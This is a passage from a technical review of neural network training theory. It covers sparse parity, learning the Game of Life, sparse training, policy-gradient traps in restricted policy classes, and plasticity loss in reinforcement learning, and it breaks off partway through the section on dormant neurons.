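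Edelman and colleagues prove a corresponding limit for gradient descent when its gradients contain a small amount of worst-case noise. Leaving out logarithmic factors, for at least one choice of connected switches, the probability that training learns anything about them is at most about

$$\frac{2\,r\,T\,m}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where $r$ is the number of parameters, $T$ the number of training steps, $m$ the number of examples and $\binom nk$ the number of possible sets. For ten switches out of 100, a network with 10,000 parameters, 10,000 examples and 1,000 steps has at most about a 1.2% chance. Ten times as many parameters, examples or steps would each raise the limit tenfold, and so would ten independent restarts.

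They also prove that networks can make this trade for even values of $k$. In their construction, each neuron starts with $s$ randomly chosen input weights set to 1 and the rest to 0. A neuron is lucky if its $s$ inputs include all $k$ that matter, which happens with probability of about $(s/n)^k$. A lucky neuron needs far fewer examples to pick out the right inputs, because it has fewer irrelevant ones to rule out. The required width and number of examples grow as

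$$\text{width}\propto\left(\frac ns\right)^k,\qquad \text{examples}\propto n^2\log n\left(\frac sk\right)^{k-1}.$$

With $k=4$, halving $s$ therefore requires 16 times as many neurons but only an eighth as many examples. If $s$ is instead a fixed share of $n$, the required width doesn't grow with the number of switches, but the required number of examples grows roughly as $n^{k+1}$. So a narrow network can learn the task, but it needs more data than a wide one.

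This benefit of width differs from the one in the kernel proofs of the previous section. Methods that use fixed kernel features need on the order of $n^k$ examples for sparse parity, however wide the network is. In the construction by Edelman and colleagues, width helps because the neurons change during training, and a wider network has more of them searching at once.

Edelman and colleagues checked this with about 200,000 training runs, using widths from 10 to 100,000 and between 100 and a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and finished in fewer steps. Results were similar when they also tried ordinary random starting weights. Extra width almost always helped on real data too, in 16 classification tasks based on tables of numbers.

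### Learning the Game of Life

Parity is designed to be hard, but Conway's Game of Life has a much simpler rule, and researchers know the smallest network of a standard type that can compute it. The game is played on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A cell will be alive in the next step if it has exactly three live neighbours, or if it is alive now and has exactly two. Otherwise it will be dead.

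Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, wrote down a network with 25 parameters that computes this rule. It applies the same small calculation to every cell, so it works on a grid of any size. Let $N$ be the number of live neighbours and $c$ the cell's current state, 1 or 0. Two ReLU neurons compute

$$a=\max\{0,\,N+0.1c-3\},\qquad b=\max\{0,\,N+c-2\},$$

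and a third computes $\max\{0,\,b-10a\}$. The result is 1 if the cell will be alive and 0 if it will be dead. For a dead cell with three live neighbours, $a=0$ and $b=1$, so the result is 1. With four live neighbours, $a=1$ and $b=2$, so $b-10a$ is negative and the result is 0. An output neuron then turns the result into a probability.

Springer and Kenyon trained 64 networks of this size from random starting weights, each on a million random boards. Only three learned the rule. To succeed more than half the time, the network had to be three times as wide, with about 85 parameters instead of 25.

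Predicting several steps ahead was much harder. For two steps, none of the 64 minimal networks succeeded, and networks had to be four times the minimum width to succeed more than half the time. For three to five steps, even 24 times the minimum width was not enough. At three steps, a network that wide has about 25,000 parameters, compared with 71 in the minimal one. Of all the experiments described so far, these results are the strongest evidence that some tasks need heavy overparameterisation under standard training.

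When Springer and Kenyon flipped the sign of just one weight in a successful start, training failed about 20% of the time. When they flipped one sign in an already trained network and trained it again, about 90% of runs failed. A wrong sign also trapped the anti-aligned neurons in the planted experiments.

The training boards also affected the success rate. When 35% of the cells on each board were alive, the minimal network succeeded in 14% of runs. At that rate, it takes about 31 runs instead of 96 to have a 99% chance of at least one success.

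Two later papers show that small networks can learn the one-step rule much more reliably. In *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, Bibin and Dereventsov (2024) removed the output neuron, which left 23 parameters, and tuned the learning rate. Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, kept Springer and Kenyon's design but tried other activation functions. The table shows results for networks with the minimum number of neurons needed with ReLU, trained on random boards with Adam.

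| Source | Activation | Parameters | Runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and Kenyon | ReLU | 25 | 64 | 4.7% |
| Bibin and Dereventsov | ReLU | 23 | 100 | 24% |
| Bibin and Dereventsov | tanh (S-shaped) | 23 | 100 | 89% |
| Ahmed and Davis | ReLU | 25 | 16 | 0% |
| Ahmed and Davis | tanh (S-shaped) | 25 | 16 | 0% |
| Ahmed and Davis | SiLU | 25 | 16 | 94% |
| Ahmed and Davis | ReLU with a learned slope for negative inputs | 28 | 128 | 97% |
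| Ahmed and Davis | learned quadratic | 34 | 128 | 100% |

The perfect score of the quadratic networks is a little misleading, because they are larger than their task requires. With $u=N+c/2$, a cell will be alive exactly when $u$ is between 2.5 and 3.5, so $(u-3)^2$ is at most 0.25 for cells that will be alive and at least 1 for the others. One quadratic neuron can therefore replace the first two ReLU neurons, and the other quadratic neuron is unnecessary. The size a task requires thus depends on the activation function.

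The 89% success rate for tanh is better evidence against the need for extra width. A single tanh neuron's output either only rises or only falls as its weighted input grows, but a cell lives only if it has neither too few nor too many live neighbours. The task therefore requires at least two such neurons, and the network has only two.

Ahmed and Davis's failure with tanh seems to contradict this, but Bibin and Dereventsov used a learning rate 30 times as high, a different output layer, and boards with 38% of cells alive instead of 50%. It isn't clear which of these differences mattered. When minimal networks fail in one experiment, the cause may be its training settings.

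The advantage shrinks on harder versions of the task. For two steps, Bibin and Dereventsov's tanh networks succeeded in 44% of runs when the same 23 weights computed both steps, and in 15% when each step had its own weights. Training on a single carefully designed board instead of random ones raised these rates to 81% and 68%. For three or more steps, no minimal network succeeded with any training method they tried. Ahmed and Davis tested only one step, so it is not known whether a better activation would also help with several steps.

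### Keeping a network small throughout training

If large networks learn well because they offer many possible connections, a small network might get the same benefit by changing its connections as it learns. In static sparse training, the network has only a small share of the possible connections and keeps the same ones throughout. *NeuroTrails* (2025) describes this approach as highly sensitive to which connections are chosen at the start. Dynamic sparse training regularly removes some connections and adds the same number elsewhere, so the total never grows (*Embedded Federated Feature Selection with Dynamic Sparse Training*, 2025).

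A network trained this way can try many connections over time while using only a small fraction of them at once. If it uses 100,000 of a million possible connections and replaces a tenth of them 90 times, it could try every possible connection.

Results on several image tasks count against the claim that a network must have all its weights throughout training. *Sparse-to-Sparse Training of Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a network that had just 1% of the possible connections yet outperformed dense networks, which have all of them, on several image classification tasks. In *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks* (2025), two image models were more accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, after the researchers made them sparse.

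Full-size training still has an advantage in other cases. The same 2025 paper found that the language model GPT-2 small predicted text better when the researchers trained it at full size and then pruned it, although this took much more computation. *AC/DC on a Budget* (2026) reports that networks pruned before training often fall short of those pruned after a period of full-size training, and calls the benefit of this period "currently irreplaceable". The paper's experiments alternate between training all the weights and training only a small share. The full-size phases reveal missing connections with large gradients and help correct weights with the wrong sign. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) describes dynamic sparse training as still underexplored for large language models.

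Some dynamic methods also calculate gradients for connections the network doesn't currently have, to decide which ones to add. These methods avoid storing a full set of trained weights but still do some full-size computation. Sparse networks can also have as many neurons as dense ones, so successful training with few connections doesn't show that training with few neurons would work.

### Making narrow networks easier to train

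Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reduced the number of neurons instead. In *When Expressivity Meets Trainability*, they proved that $2n/d$ hidden neurons are enough for a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation to fit $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each. For 10,000 examples with 100 inputs each, that is 200 neurons.

Their method starts with pairs of neurons that have the same input weights and opposite output weights. The neurons in each pair cancel each other out, so the network's output is zero for every input. Small changes to the input weights can then produce any pattern of small outputs on the training examples, including one proportional to the correct answers. If the outputs are a thousandth of the correct answers, multiplying all the output weights by 1,000 gives an exact fit.

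Training must also keep the input weights close to their starting values. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable constraint of this kind, any point where training could stop is nearly a global minimum. They don't prove that training reaches such a point, but in their experiments the constrained method did much better than ordinary gradient descent on narrow networks. This suggests that part of the difficulty of training narrow networks comes from the training method rather than their size.

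These networks still have more weights than examples, so the result does not cover networks with fewer weights than examples. In the case above, 200 neurons have about 20,000 weights for 10,000 examples.

A network must also be wide enough to represent the solution. With several outputs, the minimum width for deep ReLU networks can be higher than the earlier figure of one more than the number of inputs. *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* (Yang, Zhou and Zhou, 2025) cites a proof that this minimum lies between $d_x+1$ and $d_x+d_y$ for $d_x$ inputs and $d_y$ outputs. For a controller with ten inputs and three outputs, the minimum is between 11 and 13 neurons per layer, though a particular task may need fewer.

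### What hardness theorems add

Finding the best weights for a network is NP-hard in the worst case, even if the network is very small. Nobody has found an efficient general method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. We should therefore not expect any training method, including one better than gradient descent, to find the best weights for every small network and every dataset in a reasonable time.

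A dataset that is extremely hard to fit with a few neurons can be easy to fit with many, because when a network has as many neurons as there are examples, fitting them usually requires only solving a linear problem for the output weights. This solution uses a much larger network, though, and may generalise poorly.

NP-hardness describes the most difficult datasets, which may not resemble a real task. It doesn't show that a typical small network is hard to train, or that a few spare neurons wouldn't be enough. For example, networks with no spare neurons usually learned the one-step Game of Life once the training settings suited it.

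The limit for sparse parity is different because it also applies to wide networks. The difficulty comes from the task itself, and extra neurons help only by adding to the search for a solution. More data, longer training or repeated attempts can replace them, so failure at one width does not by itself prove that the network is too small.

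## Why policy search can stall when the set of policies is restricted

The traps in the earlier sections come from how a network's output depends on its weights. Policy search can have traps for a different reason. An agent's actions determine which situations it meets next, so a change that would improve results if the agent kept it up can look harmful when tried only once. This can happen even with a single parameter, and even when the restricted set contains the best possible policy.

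### A trap with two states and one parameter

*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an example with two states, left and right. At each step the agent chooses to go left or right. Staying in the left state costs 1, staying in the right state costs nothing, and moving between them costs 2. The agent should minimise its total discounted cost. If the discount $\gamma$ is above 1/2, the best policy is always to go right, which costs 2 at most once.

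Because the best policy does the same thing in both states, it seems reasonable to consider only policies that do so. Let $\theta$ be the probability of going right, whichever state the agent is in. DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, study this example with a discount of 0.8, starting the agent in the left state 60% of the time and in the right state 40% of the time. The expected costs from the two states are then

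$$J_L=1+\theta+0.8\,m,\qquad J_R=2-2\theta+0.8\,m,\qquad m=(1-\theta)J_L+\theta J_R.$$

Here $m$ is the expected cost from the next state onwards. Solving for $m$ gives $5(1+2\theta-3\theta^2)$, so the expected cost over both starting states is

$$0.6J_L+0.4J_R=5.4+7.8\,\theta-12\,\theta^2 .$$

Always going left has a cost of 5.4, and always going right has a cost of 1.2. Between them, the cost rises to a peak of about 6.7 at $\theta=0.325$. Gradient descent from any lower value of $\theta$ moves to $\theta=0$ and stays there, so the values below the peak form a bad basin in the strict sense. A uniformly random starting value falls in this basin 32.5% of the time. The agent must go right more than 65% of the time to do better than always going left.

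Giving more weight to the future doesn't help. With a discount factor of 0.99, the peak is at about 0.333, and the cost at the trap is 100.4, compared with an optimal cost of 1.2.

### One parameter per state

The trap disappears if each state has its own parameter. Let $a$ be the probability of going right in the left state and $b$ the probability of going right in the right state. If both start at zero, the expected cost is 5 from the left state and 6 from the right state.

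In the right state, going right once and then always left costs $0+0.8\times6=4.8$ instead of 6, so raising $b$ helps immediately. In the left state, going right once costs $2+0.8\times6=6.8$ instead of 5, so $a$ stays at zero for now. But as $b$ rises, the right state becomes cheaper:

$$J_R=\frac{6(1-b)}{1-0.8\,b}.$$

Going right from the left state has a cost of $2+0.8J_R$. This is less than 5 once $J_R$ falls below 3.75, which happens when $b$ passes 0.75. After that, raising $a$ also lowers the total cost. The total cost falls throughout, from 5.4 at the start to 4.5 at $b=0.75$ and 1.2 when both parameters reach 1. The threshold is 0.75 for every value of $a$, and raising $b$ always lowers the total cost, so the search cannot get stuck elsewhere.

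With a shared parameter, the agent cannot make one change before the other. When it always goes left, its expected number of visits, discounted in the same way as the costs, is 4.6 to the left state and 0.4 to the right. Going right adds 1.8 to the cost of each left visit and saves 1.2 on each right visit. The slope at $\theta=0$ is therefore

$$4.6\times1.8-0.4\times1.2=7.8 .$$

The second parameter is useful only during training. Both parameters end at 1, so a single parameter could express the finished policy, but gradient descent reliably finds that policy only when there are two.

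### When policy search has no traps

The difference between the two versions depends on policy improvement. Improving a policy $\pi$ means choosing, in each state, the action with the lowest cost, assuming that the agent follows $\pi$ afterwards. The resulting policy is never worse than $\pi$. A policy class is closed under policy improvement if improving any policy in the class gives a policy that is also in the class.

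The one-parameter class is not closed. If $\theta$ is below 0.75, the improved policy goes left in the left state and right in the right state, and no single value of $\theta$ can do this. With one parameter per state, the class contains every policy, so it is closed.

Bhandari and Russo prove that policy search has no suboptimal stationary points (points where the gradient offers no way to lower the cost) if the costs change smoothly with the parameters and three further conditions hold:

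- The policy class is closed under policy improvement.
- The one-step problem has no suboptimal stationary points of its own. In this problem, a new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses all the later ones.
- The agent sometimes starts in each of the states that the best policy would visit, or in the continuous case, its starting states cover the same regions.

The proof uses the fact that the gradient of the total cost equals the gradient of the one-step problem. Write $Q_\theta(s,a)$ for the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi_\theta$, and $\eta_\theta(s)$ for the share of discounted time that the agent spends in state $s$. If $\ell(\theta)$ is the average cost per step, then

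$$\nabla\ell(\theta)=\nabla_{\theta'}\sum_s\eta_\theta(s)\,Q_\theta\big(s,\pi_{\theta'}(s)\big)\Big|_{\theta'=\theta}.$$

Suppose training stops at a stationary point. By the second condition, switching to another policy in the class for one step brings no improvement. Because the class is closed, switching to a policy outside it for one step brings none either. The agent visits all the states that matter, so no single-step change can improve the policy in any of them, which means the policy is optimal.

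The two-state example satisfies the second and third conditions, so its trap comes from the lack of closure. It also shows that a class can contain the optimal policy and still have a trap.

A closed class can be very small, however. Suppose an agent at position $s$ can move by any amount $a$, at a cost of $s^2+a^2$ per step, and its policy is to move a fixed share $\theta$ of the way back to zero, so $a=-\theta s$. With a discount of 0.8, the total cost from $s$ is $Ks^2$, where

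$$K=\frac{1+\theta^2}{1-0.8(1-\theta)^2}.$$

To improve this policy, one minimises $a^2+0.8K(s+a)^2$, which gives

$$a=-\frac{0.8K}{1+0.8K}\,s .$$

This is again a fixed share of the distance, so the class is closed. Starting from $\theta=0$, repeated improvement gives 0.8, then 0.575, then 0.554, which is very close to the optimum. Gradient descent can't get stuck at a suboptimal policy here either, even though this policy, like the shared policy in the two-state example, has only one parameter.

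This is a simple case of linear quadratic control, in which the next state depends linearly on the current state and action, and the costs are quadratic. Bhandari and Russo show that in such problems, any linear policy that has finite total cost and is a stationary point is optimal. A linear policy for a system with ten state variables and three controls has only 30 parameters.

Some sets of policies for accepting or rejecting offers are also closed. For example, someone selling a house might accept the first offer above a certain price. The improved policy accepts any offer worth more than waiting, so it also uses a price threshold.

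Closure is not needed when a task has a fixed number of periods and each period has its own parameters. It is then enough for the class to contain an optimal policy, under similar conditions on the one-step problems and the starting states. Bhandari and Russo apply this to a shop that chooses a target stock level for each period. No decisions follow the last period, so a stationary point must have the best target for that period. It must then also have the best target for the period before, and so on back to the first. The search must sometimes start in later periods, which is usually easy in a simulator.

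### When a class is almost closed

Most policy classes are not exactly closed. Bhandari and Russo therefore also consider classes that contain a policy almost as good as the improved one. If the best policy in the class falls short of the improved policy by at most $\epsilon$ per step in the one-step problem, a stationary point costs at most

$$\frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon$$

more per step than the optimum. The number $\kappa$ reflects how well the starting states match the states that the best policy visits.

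In the two-state example, a small shortfall has a large effect. An agent that always goes left spends 8% of its discounted time in the right state, where it could save 1.2. The improved policy would save 0.096 per step, but no policy in the class saves anything, so the shortfall is 0.096. The best policy spends 88% of its discounted time in the right state, where only 40% of runs start, so $\kappa$ is at most $0.88/0.4=2.2$. With a discount of 0.8, the theorem limits the loss to $2.2\times0.096/0.2\approx1.06$ per step. The actual loss is $1.08-0.24=0.84$, the difference between the per-step costs of the trap and the optimum. The theorem defines $\epsilon$ as the largest shortfall for any policy in the class, but its proof only requires the shortfall of the policy where training stops.

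*Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (Russo, 2020) gives a better guarantee for policies that treat groups of states alike. Suppose that, for every policy in the class, taking the same action in any two states of a group leads to total rewards that differ by at most $\epsilon$. If every group also has some chance of containing the starting state, then any stationary point is within $2\epsilon$ per step of the best possible policy, and this bound does not grow as the discount factor approaches 1.

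Sharing parameters between states does not always harm policy search. In one of Russo's experiments, 200 states were grouped into 100 pairs, and policy search reached the optimal policy even though it had to choose the same action for both states in a pair. Approximate policy iteration, a classical method that estimates the value of each action and then switches to the best one, grouped the states in the same way but ended up alternating between two bad policies.

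The guarantee is useless for the two-state example because the states are too different. Going right incurs a penalty of 2 in the left state and none in the right state, so $\epsilon$ is 2 and the bound is 4 per step, which is more than the agent can ever incur.

### Looking several steps ahead

DeWeese and Qu attribute the trap to the fact that the gradient depends only on single deviations from the current policy. Suppose the agent always goes left, and we raise the probability of going right at each step from zero to a small number $\delta$. The probability of going right at two particular steps is $\delta^2$, and at three it is $\delta^3$. These become negligible compared with $\delta$ as $\delta$ shrinks, so they don't affect the gradient.

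The gradient therefore compares always going left with going right once and then returning. From the left state, moving right and moving back each cost 2, and the agent never stays in the right state at zero cost. The benefit of going right comes from doing it repeatedly, which the gradient at $\theta=0$ doesn't include.

The proposed remedy is to make the agent commit to a choice for longer. A random policy can be treated as a random choice among deterministic policies, which in the example are "always left" and "always right". Ordinary policy search in effect makes this choice again at every step. In the $k$-step version, the agent follows the chosen policy for $k$ steps before choosing again, and the gradient measures the effect of all $k$ steps together.

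The table shows the effect of this when the agent otherwise always goes left. Going right for $k$ steps from the left state has a cost of $2+0.8^k\times6$, compared with 5 for staying. From the right state, the cost is $0.8^k\times6$, compared with 6.

| Steps, $k$ | Extra cost from the left state | Saving from the right state | Slope of the cost at $\theta=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.20 | 7.80 |
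| 2 | 0.84 | 2.16 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 2.93 | −1.05 |

At three steps, going right is still slightly worse from the left state, but the saving in the right state outweighs this, so the trap is gone. The peak at 0.325 has also disappeared, as DeWeese and Qu found in their simulation. For very large $k$, the cost is almost a straight line from 5.4 to 1.2.

They also prove a general guarantee. If costs lie between $-g_{\max}$ and $g_{\max}$, then at any stationary point that is a local minimum or has zero gradient, a randomly chosen policy costs on average at most

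$$\frac{8\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,g_{\max}$$

more in total than the best deterministic policy in the class. In the example, this is $80\times0.8^k$. The trap costs 4.2 more than the optimum, so the guarantee rules it out only from $k=14$, although three steps are enough in practice.

The guarantee compares the result with the best policy in the restricted class, which could be poor. It also assumes that training can give any probability to any deterministic policy in the class. If an agent can distinguish ten situations and has four actions, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, such policies. For neural networks, keeping a separate probability for each policy is impractical. DeWeese and Qu suggest using generative models to represent these probabilities, but their experiments use only small problems with known rules.

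Looking further ahead also takes more computation. If the environment is random, the agent has to simulate many $k$-step runs to estimate the gradient. As $k$ grows, this approaches a full evaluation of every candidate policy, which is what policy search is supposed to avoid.

### Guarantees for very wide policy networks

A wide network can represent many different policies, so we might expect its set of policies to be nearly closed. Two papers use the kernel and mean-field approaches described earlier to prove that policy search succeeds in very wide networks with one hidden layer.

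Wang, Cai and colleagues (2019) take the kernel approach in *Neural Policy Gradient Methods*. Their policy network gives each action a score, and actions with higher scores are more probable. A critic of the same design estimates the return from each action. Both networks start with the same random weights, so they have nearly the same features throughout training. This makes the critic's estimates suitable for improving the policy.

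They prove that natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step for how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities, reaches a globally optimal policy. Ordinary policy gradient reaches a stationary point, and under further conditions all stationary points are globally optimal. The main assumptions are:

- For every policy, the return from each action must be a function that the random starting features can represent, with limited coefficients.
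- The weights must stay within a distance $R$ of their starting values.
- The states and actions that the agent meets must be sufficiently spread out.

The first assumption has much of the effect that closure has in Bhandari and Russo's theorem. If the network can represent the return from every action, it can raise the scores of the better actions in each state. DeWeese and Qu accordingly count this paper among those whose assumptions rule out poor local optima or whose guarantees are meaningful only under similar assumptions.

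The required width is enormous. After $T$ updates, the critic's errors can contribute up to about $R^{9/4}m^{-1/8}\sqrt T$ to the bound on the squared gradient, where $m$ is the number of neurons. Wang and colleagues want this to be no more than about $1/\sqrt T$, which requires

$$m\ge T^8R^{18},$$

leaving out constants. For 100 updates and $R=2$, this is about $2.6\times10^{21}$ neurons. As with the supervised theorems, this width is sufficient but may not be necessary.

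Agazzi and Lu (2020), in *Global optimality of softmax policy gradient with single hidden layer neural networks*, use the mean-field approach to extend Chizat and Bach's argument to reinforcement learning. The original argument relies on the loss being convex in the network's output, as it is in supervised learning, but the expected return is not. Agazzi and Lu instead rely on the network's ability to approximate any function.

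Their argument is easiest to follow when there is only one state. Each action $a$ has a reward $r(a)$, and the network gives it a score $f(a)$. The agent also receives a bonus for acting unpredictably, with weight $\tau$, which encourages exploration. Suppose training has stopped and there are neurons with every possible combination of weights. No neuron's output weight can then improve the result, so

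$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\phi(a;w)\,\big(r(a)-\tau f(a)-c\big)\right]=0\quad\text{for every }w,$$

where $\phi(a;w)$ is the output of a neuron with input weights $w$, and $c$ is the average of $r-\tau f$. If combinations of neurons can approximate any function, the expression in round brackets must be zero for essentially all actions. The scores are then $r(a)/\tau$ plus a constant, which is the optimal policy with the bonus included.

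Agazzi and Lu prove a similar result for problems with continuous states and actions. They also show that training cannot converge to a suboptimal point if the neurons' initial weights cover all possible values. They assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Their theorem does not give a finite width that is sufficient, or a rate of convergence.

The bonus also changes which policy is optimal. With two actions worth 1 and 0, the optimal policy picks the better one 73% of the time if $\tau=1$ and more than 99.99% of the time if $\tau=0.1$.

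### Traps that come from poor exploration

Insufficient exploration can trap policy search even when the policy class contains every policy. This happens in the two-state example if the agent always starts in the left state and each state has its own parameter, $a$ for the left and $b$ for the right, with both at zero. The agent never visits the right state, so $b$ doesn't change. While $b$ is zero, going right from the left state makes things worse, so $a$ doesn't change either.

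Starting some runs in the right state fixes this, as shown earlier. But with a shared parameter, the search can still get stuck at $\theta=0$ wherever the runs start. Even if every run starts in the right state, the cost is $6+6\theta-12\theta^2$, which rises from $\theta=0$. Using more varied starting states can therefore help diagnose a stalled policy. If the policy then improves, the problem was exploration. If it stays stuck even though its runs cover all the important states, the restriction on the policy class is a more likely cause.

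DeWeese and Qu give a larger example of poor exploration, with seven squares in a row. The agent starts on square 4 and can move left, move right or stay. Square 1 gives a reward of 1 per step and square 7 a reward of 20, but squares 5 and 6 each give a reward of −3. With a discount of 0.9, always going left gives a total reward of 7.29 and always going right gives 140.67. An agent that always goes left is stuck, because one step to the right only takes it to square 5, where it receives −3 before turning back.

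The agent can choose any action on any square, so its policy is not restricted. If it sometimes started on square 6, it would find that stepping right once earns about 15.2 in total, even if it always went left afterwards, while going left immediately earns 0.2. The $k$-step method can also escape this trap, because following "always right" for long enough takes the agent to square 7. We therefore cannot tell which kind of trap it was from the method's success.

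A policy can also appear stuck because it is almost deterministic. Networks often produce probabilities through a softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With two actions, changing an action's score changes its probability $p$ at a rate of $p(1-p)$. At $p=0.001$, this rate is about 0.001, so even a helpful change takes many steps. Bhandari and Russo note that an unregularised softmax policy generally has no stationary points, because the best policy would require infinitely large scores. Natural policy gradient reduces the slowdown by correcting for how little the probabilities respond to changes in the scores.

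### Whether small networks have the same problem

Policy search might also get stuck with a small network, but the two-state example does not prove this. Search gets stuck in that example because one parameter controls both states, and even a tiny network can control them separately. If the input $x$ is −1 for the left state and 1 for the right, a single neuron with an S-shaped activation $\sigma$ can compute the probability of going right as $\sigma(wx+b)$. Its weight $w$ and bias $b$ can produce any pair of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

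Even a network with a million neurons would have the same restriction if the agent couldn't see which state it was in, because it would get the same input in both states and have to give the same probability of going right. The restricted classes that DeWeese and Qu have in mind mostly come from such limits on what agents can observe. In one of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive a reward of 3 if both choose 0 or 10 if both choose 1. An agent loses 5 when it changes its number, and neither can see the other's number, however large its network is. They can get stuck at 0, with a total reward of 24.2 instead of 95.8.

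When there are many more states than neurons, a small network usually can't set every action probability independently. A change that helps in one state then also changes the policy in others, which could create traps like the one in the two-state example. But the linear policies above also link every state to every other and have no traps. Whether traps appear depends on which states share parameters, how similar their best actions are, and how often the agent visits them, so the number of parameters isn't enough to predict it.

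Small networks may also violate the other main condition of Bhandari and Russo's theorem, that the one-step problem has no traps. For a neural network, this problem resembles the fitting problems in earlier sections, where training networks with just enough neurons often ended in spurious minima. So even if a policy class is closed under policy improvement, gradient descent may fail to find the improved policy within it. Extra neurons could bring the class closer to closure and make the one-step problem easier.

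Showing that a particular small policy is in such a trap requires a better policy of the same size, accurate gradients, and runs that cover the important states. If the small policy still remains stuck under these conditions and a larger one trained the same way does not, the extra parameters have helped with training itself.

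## How networks lose the ability to learn during reinforcement learning

The traps in the previous section exist even when the gradients are exact. A policy can also stop improving because of plasticity loss, in which continued training leaves its networks worse at fitting new targets than fresh networks of the same size would be.

### Targets that move

In supervised learning, the examples and their correct answers usually stay the same throughout training. In reinforcement learning, both change. The agent collects its own data, so a change in its policy also changes which situations it learns from. In addition, many methods train the critic on answers that come partly from the critic itself. Let $Q(s,a)$ be its estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. When the agent receives a reward $r$ and reaches a new state $s'$, the target for $Q(s,a)$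 is

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

This is called bootstrapping. Suppose a corridor has three squares, leaving the last one earns a reward of 1, and the discount is 0.9. If all estimates start at zero, the first round of targets is 0, 0 and 1. Once the critic has fitted these, the targets become 0, 0.9 and 1, and a round later 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The critic therefore has to fit three different functions in turn, and only the last is correct. Most programs compute the targets with a delayed copy of the critic, so the targets change less often, but they still change.

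Bootstrapping can also make the critic's estimates grow without limit. Suppose all rewards are zero, and the estimate for the next state is always twice the estimate for the current one because the two states share weights. If the current estimate is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the target is $0.9\times2=1.8$. Raising the estimate towards 1.8 also raises the target, so the estimate keeps growing even though the true value is zero.

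### How a poor start limits later learning

An agent with a mediocre policy mostly sees the situations that policy leads to. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes the problem of coverage as the question of whether such data is enough to improve the policy, and notes that deep reinforcement learning relies on various heuristics for exploration. *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives an early example. An agent playing the Atari game Seaquest was stuck at the same low score, with some parts of the game undiscovered, until a simple rule made it take more random actions. The paper calls this a local optimum, but the rule worked by giving the agent new experience.

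*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents can overfit their first experiences and then fail to learn from later ones, even when the later data is better. In one experiment, an agent used soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method for continuous control, to learn to make a simulated four-legged robot run. It collected 100 data points, trained on them for 100,000 updates and then continued normally. After almost a million new steps, it had still not recovered.

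Ordinary methods also favour early experience, although no practical method trains that long on so little data. Many agents store their experience in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of it. If an agent keeps everything and draws one stored item at random after each step, then over a million steps it uses the first item about 14 times on average and an item from the halfway point about 0.7 times. Both figures scale in proportion to the replay ratio, which is the number of updates per step.

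A second experiment tested whether poor performance came from bad data or bad learning. Nikishin and colleagues trained an agent with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had already collected enough data for a good policy but could not learn from it. In another stalled run, the agent had to swing up a pole for a rare reward and had reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts.

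### Falling feature rank

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause in the critic's features, the outputs of its last hidden layer. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix that lists these features for many states and actions, and let $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_d$ be its singular values, which measure how strongly the features vary in each of $d$ independent directions. The effective rank is the number of directions that account for 99% of the total:

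$$\mathrm{srank}(\Phi)=\min\left\{k:\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i}\ge0.99\right\}.$$

A feature matrix whose four singular values are all 25 has an effective rank of 4. If the values are 90, 9, 0.9 and 0.1, the effective rank is 2.

On Atari games, Kumar and colleagues found that the effective rank rose at first and then fell steeply, often to between 20 and 100 for a layer with 512 neurons. Performance usually fell with it. A critic with few independent features can fit few patterns of answers, however wide it is. The earlier theorem on networks with as many neurons as examples also relies on the features being independent.

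Several controls point to bootstrapping as the cause. The rank still fell when the dataset was four times as large, but it did not fall when the critic learned from the returns the agent received instead of from its own estimates. In a small grid world, the rank fell even when Kumar and colleagues gave the critic new random weights before each round of fitting, so damage that builds up in the weights can't explain that result.

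Their theoretical analysis suggests another explanation. If each round of fitting stops early, it learns strong patterns more fully than weak ones, so the next round's targets have already lost some detail. A reward nine steps ahead affects the current estimate only after ten rounds. If each round keeps 99% of one pattern and 80% of another, ten rounds leave about 90% of the first and 11% of the second.

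More recent work still treats rank loss as a symptom of plasticity loss. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) develops a theory that links changing data and targets to a loss of both rank and gradient, the signal that drives learning. But Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026), in *AltNet*, conclude that the precise cause of plasticity loss remains unknown. They cite work showing that for any proposed symptom, one can construct cases where its link to plasticity disappears or reverses.

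### Dormant neurons

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many neurons had become inactive. For neuron $i$ in a layer of $H$ neurons, with output $h_i(x)$ on input $x$, they define the score

$$s_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac1H\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|}.$$

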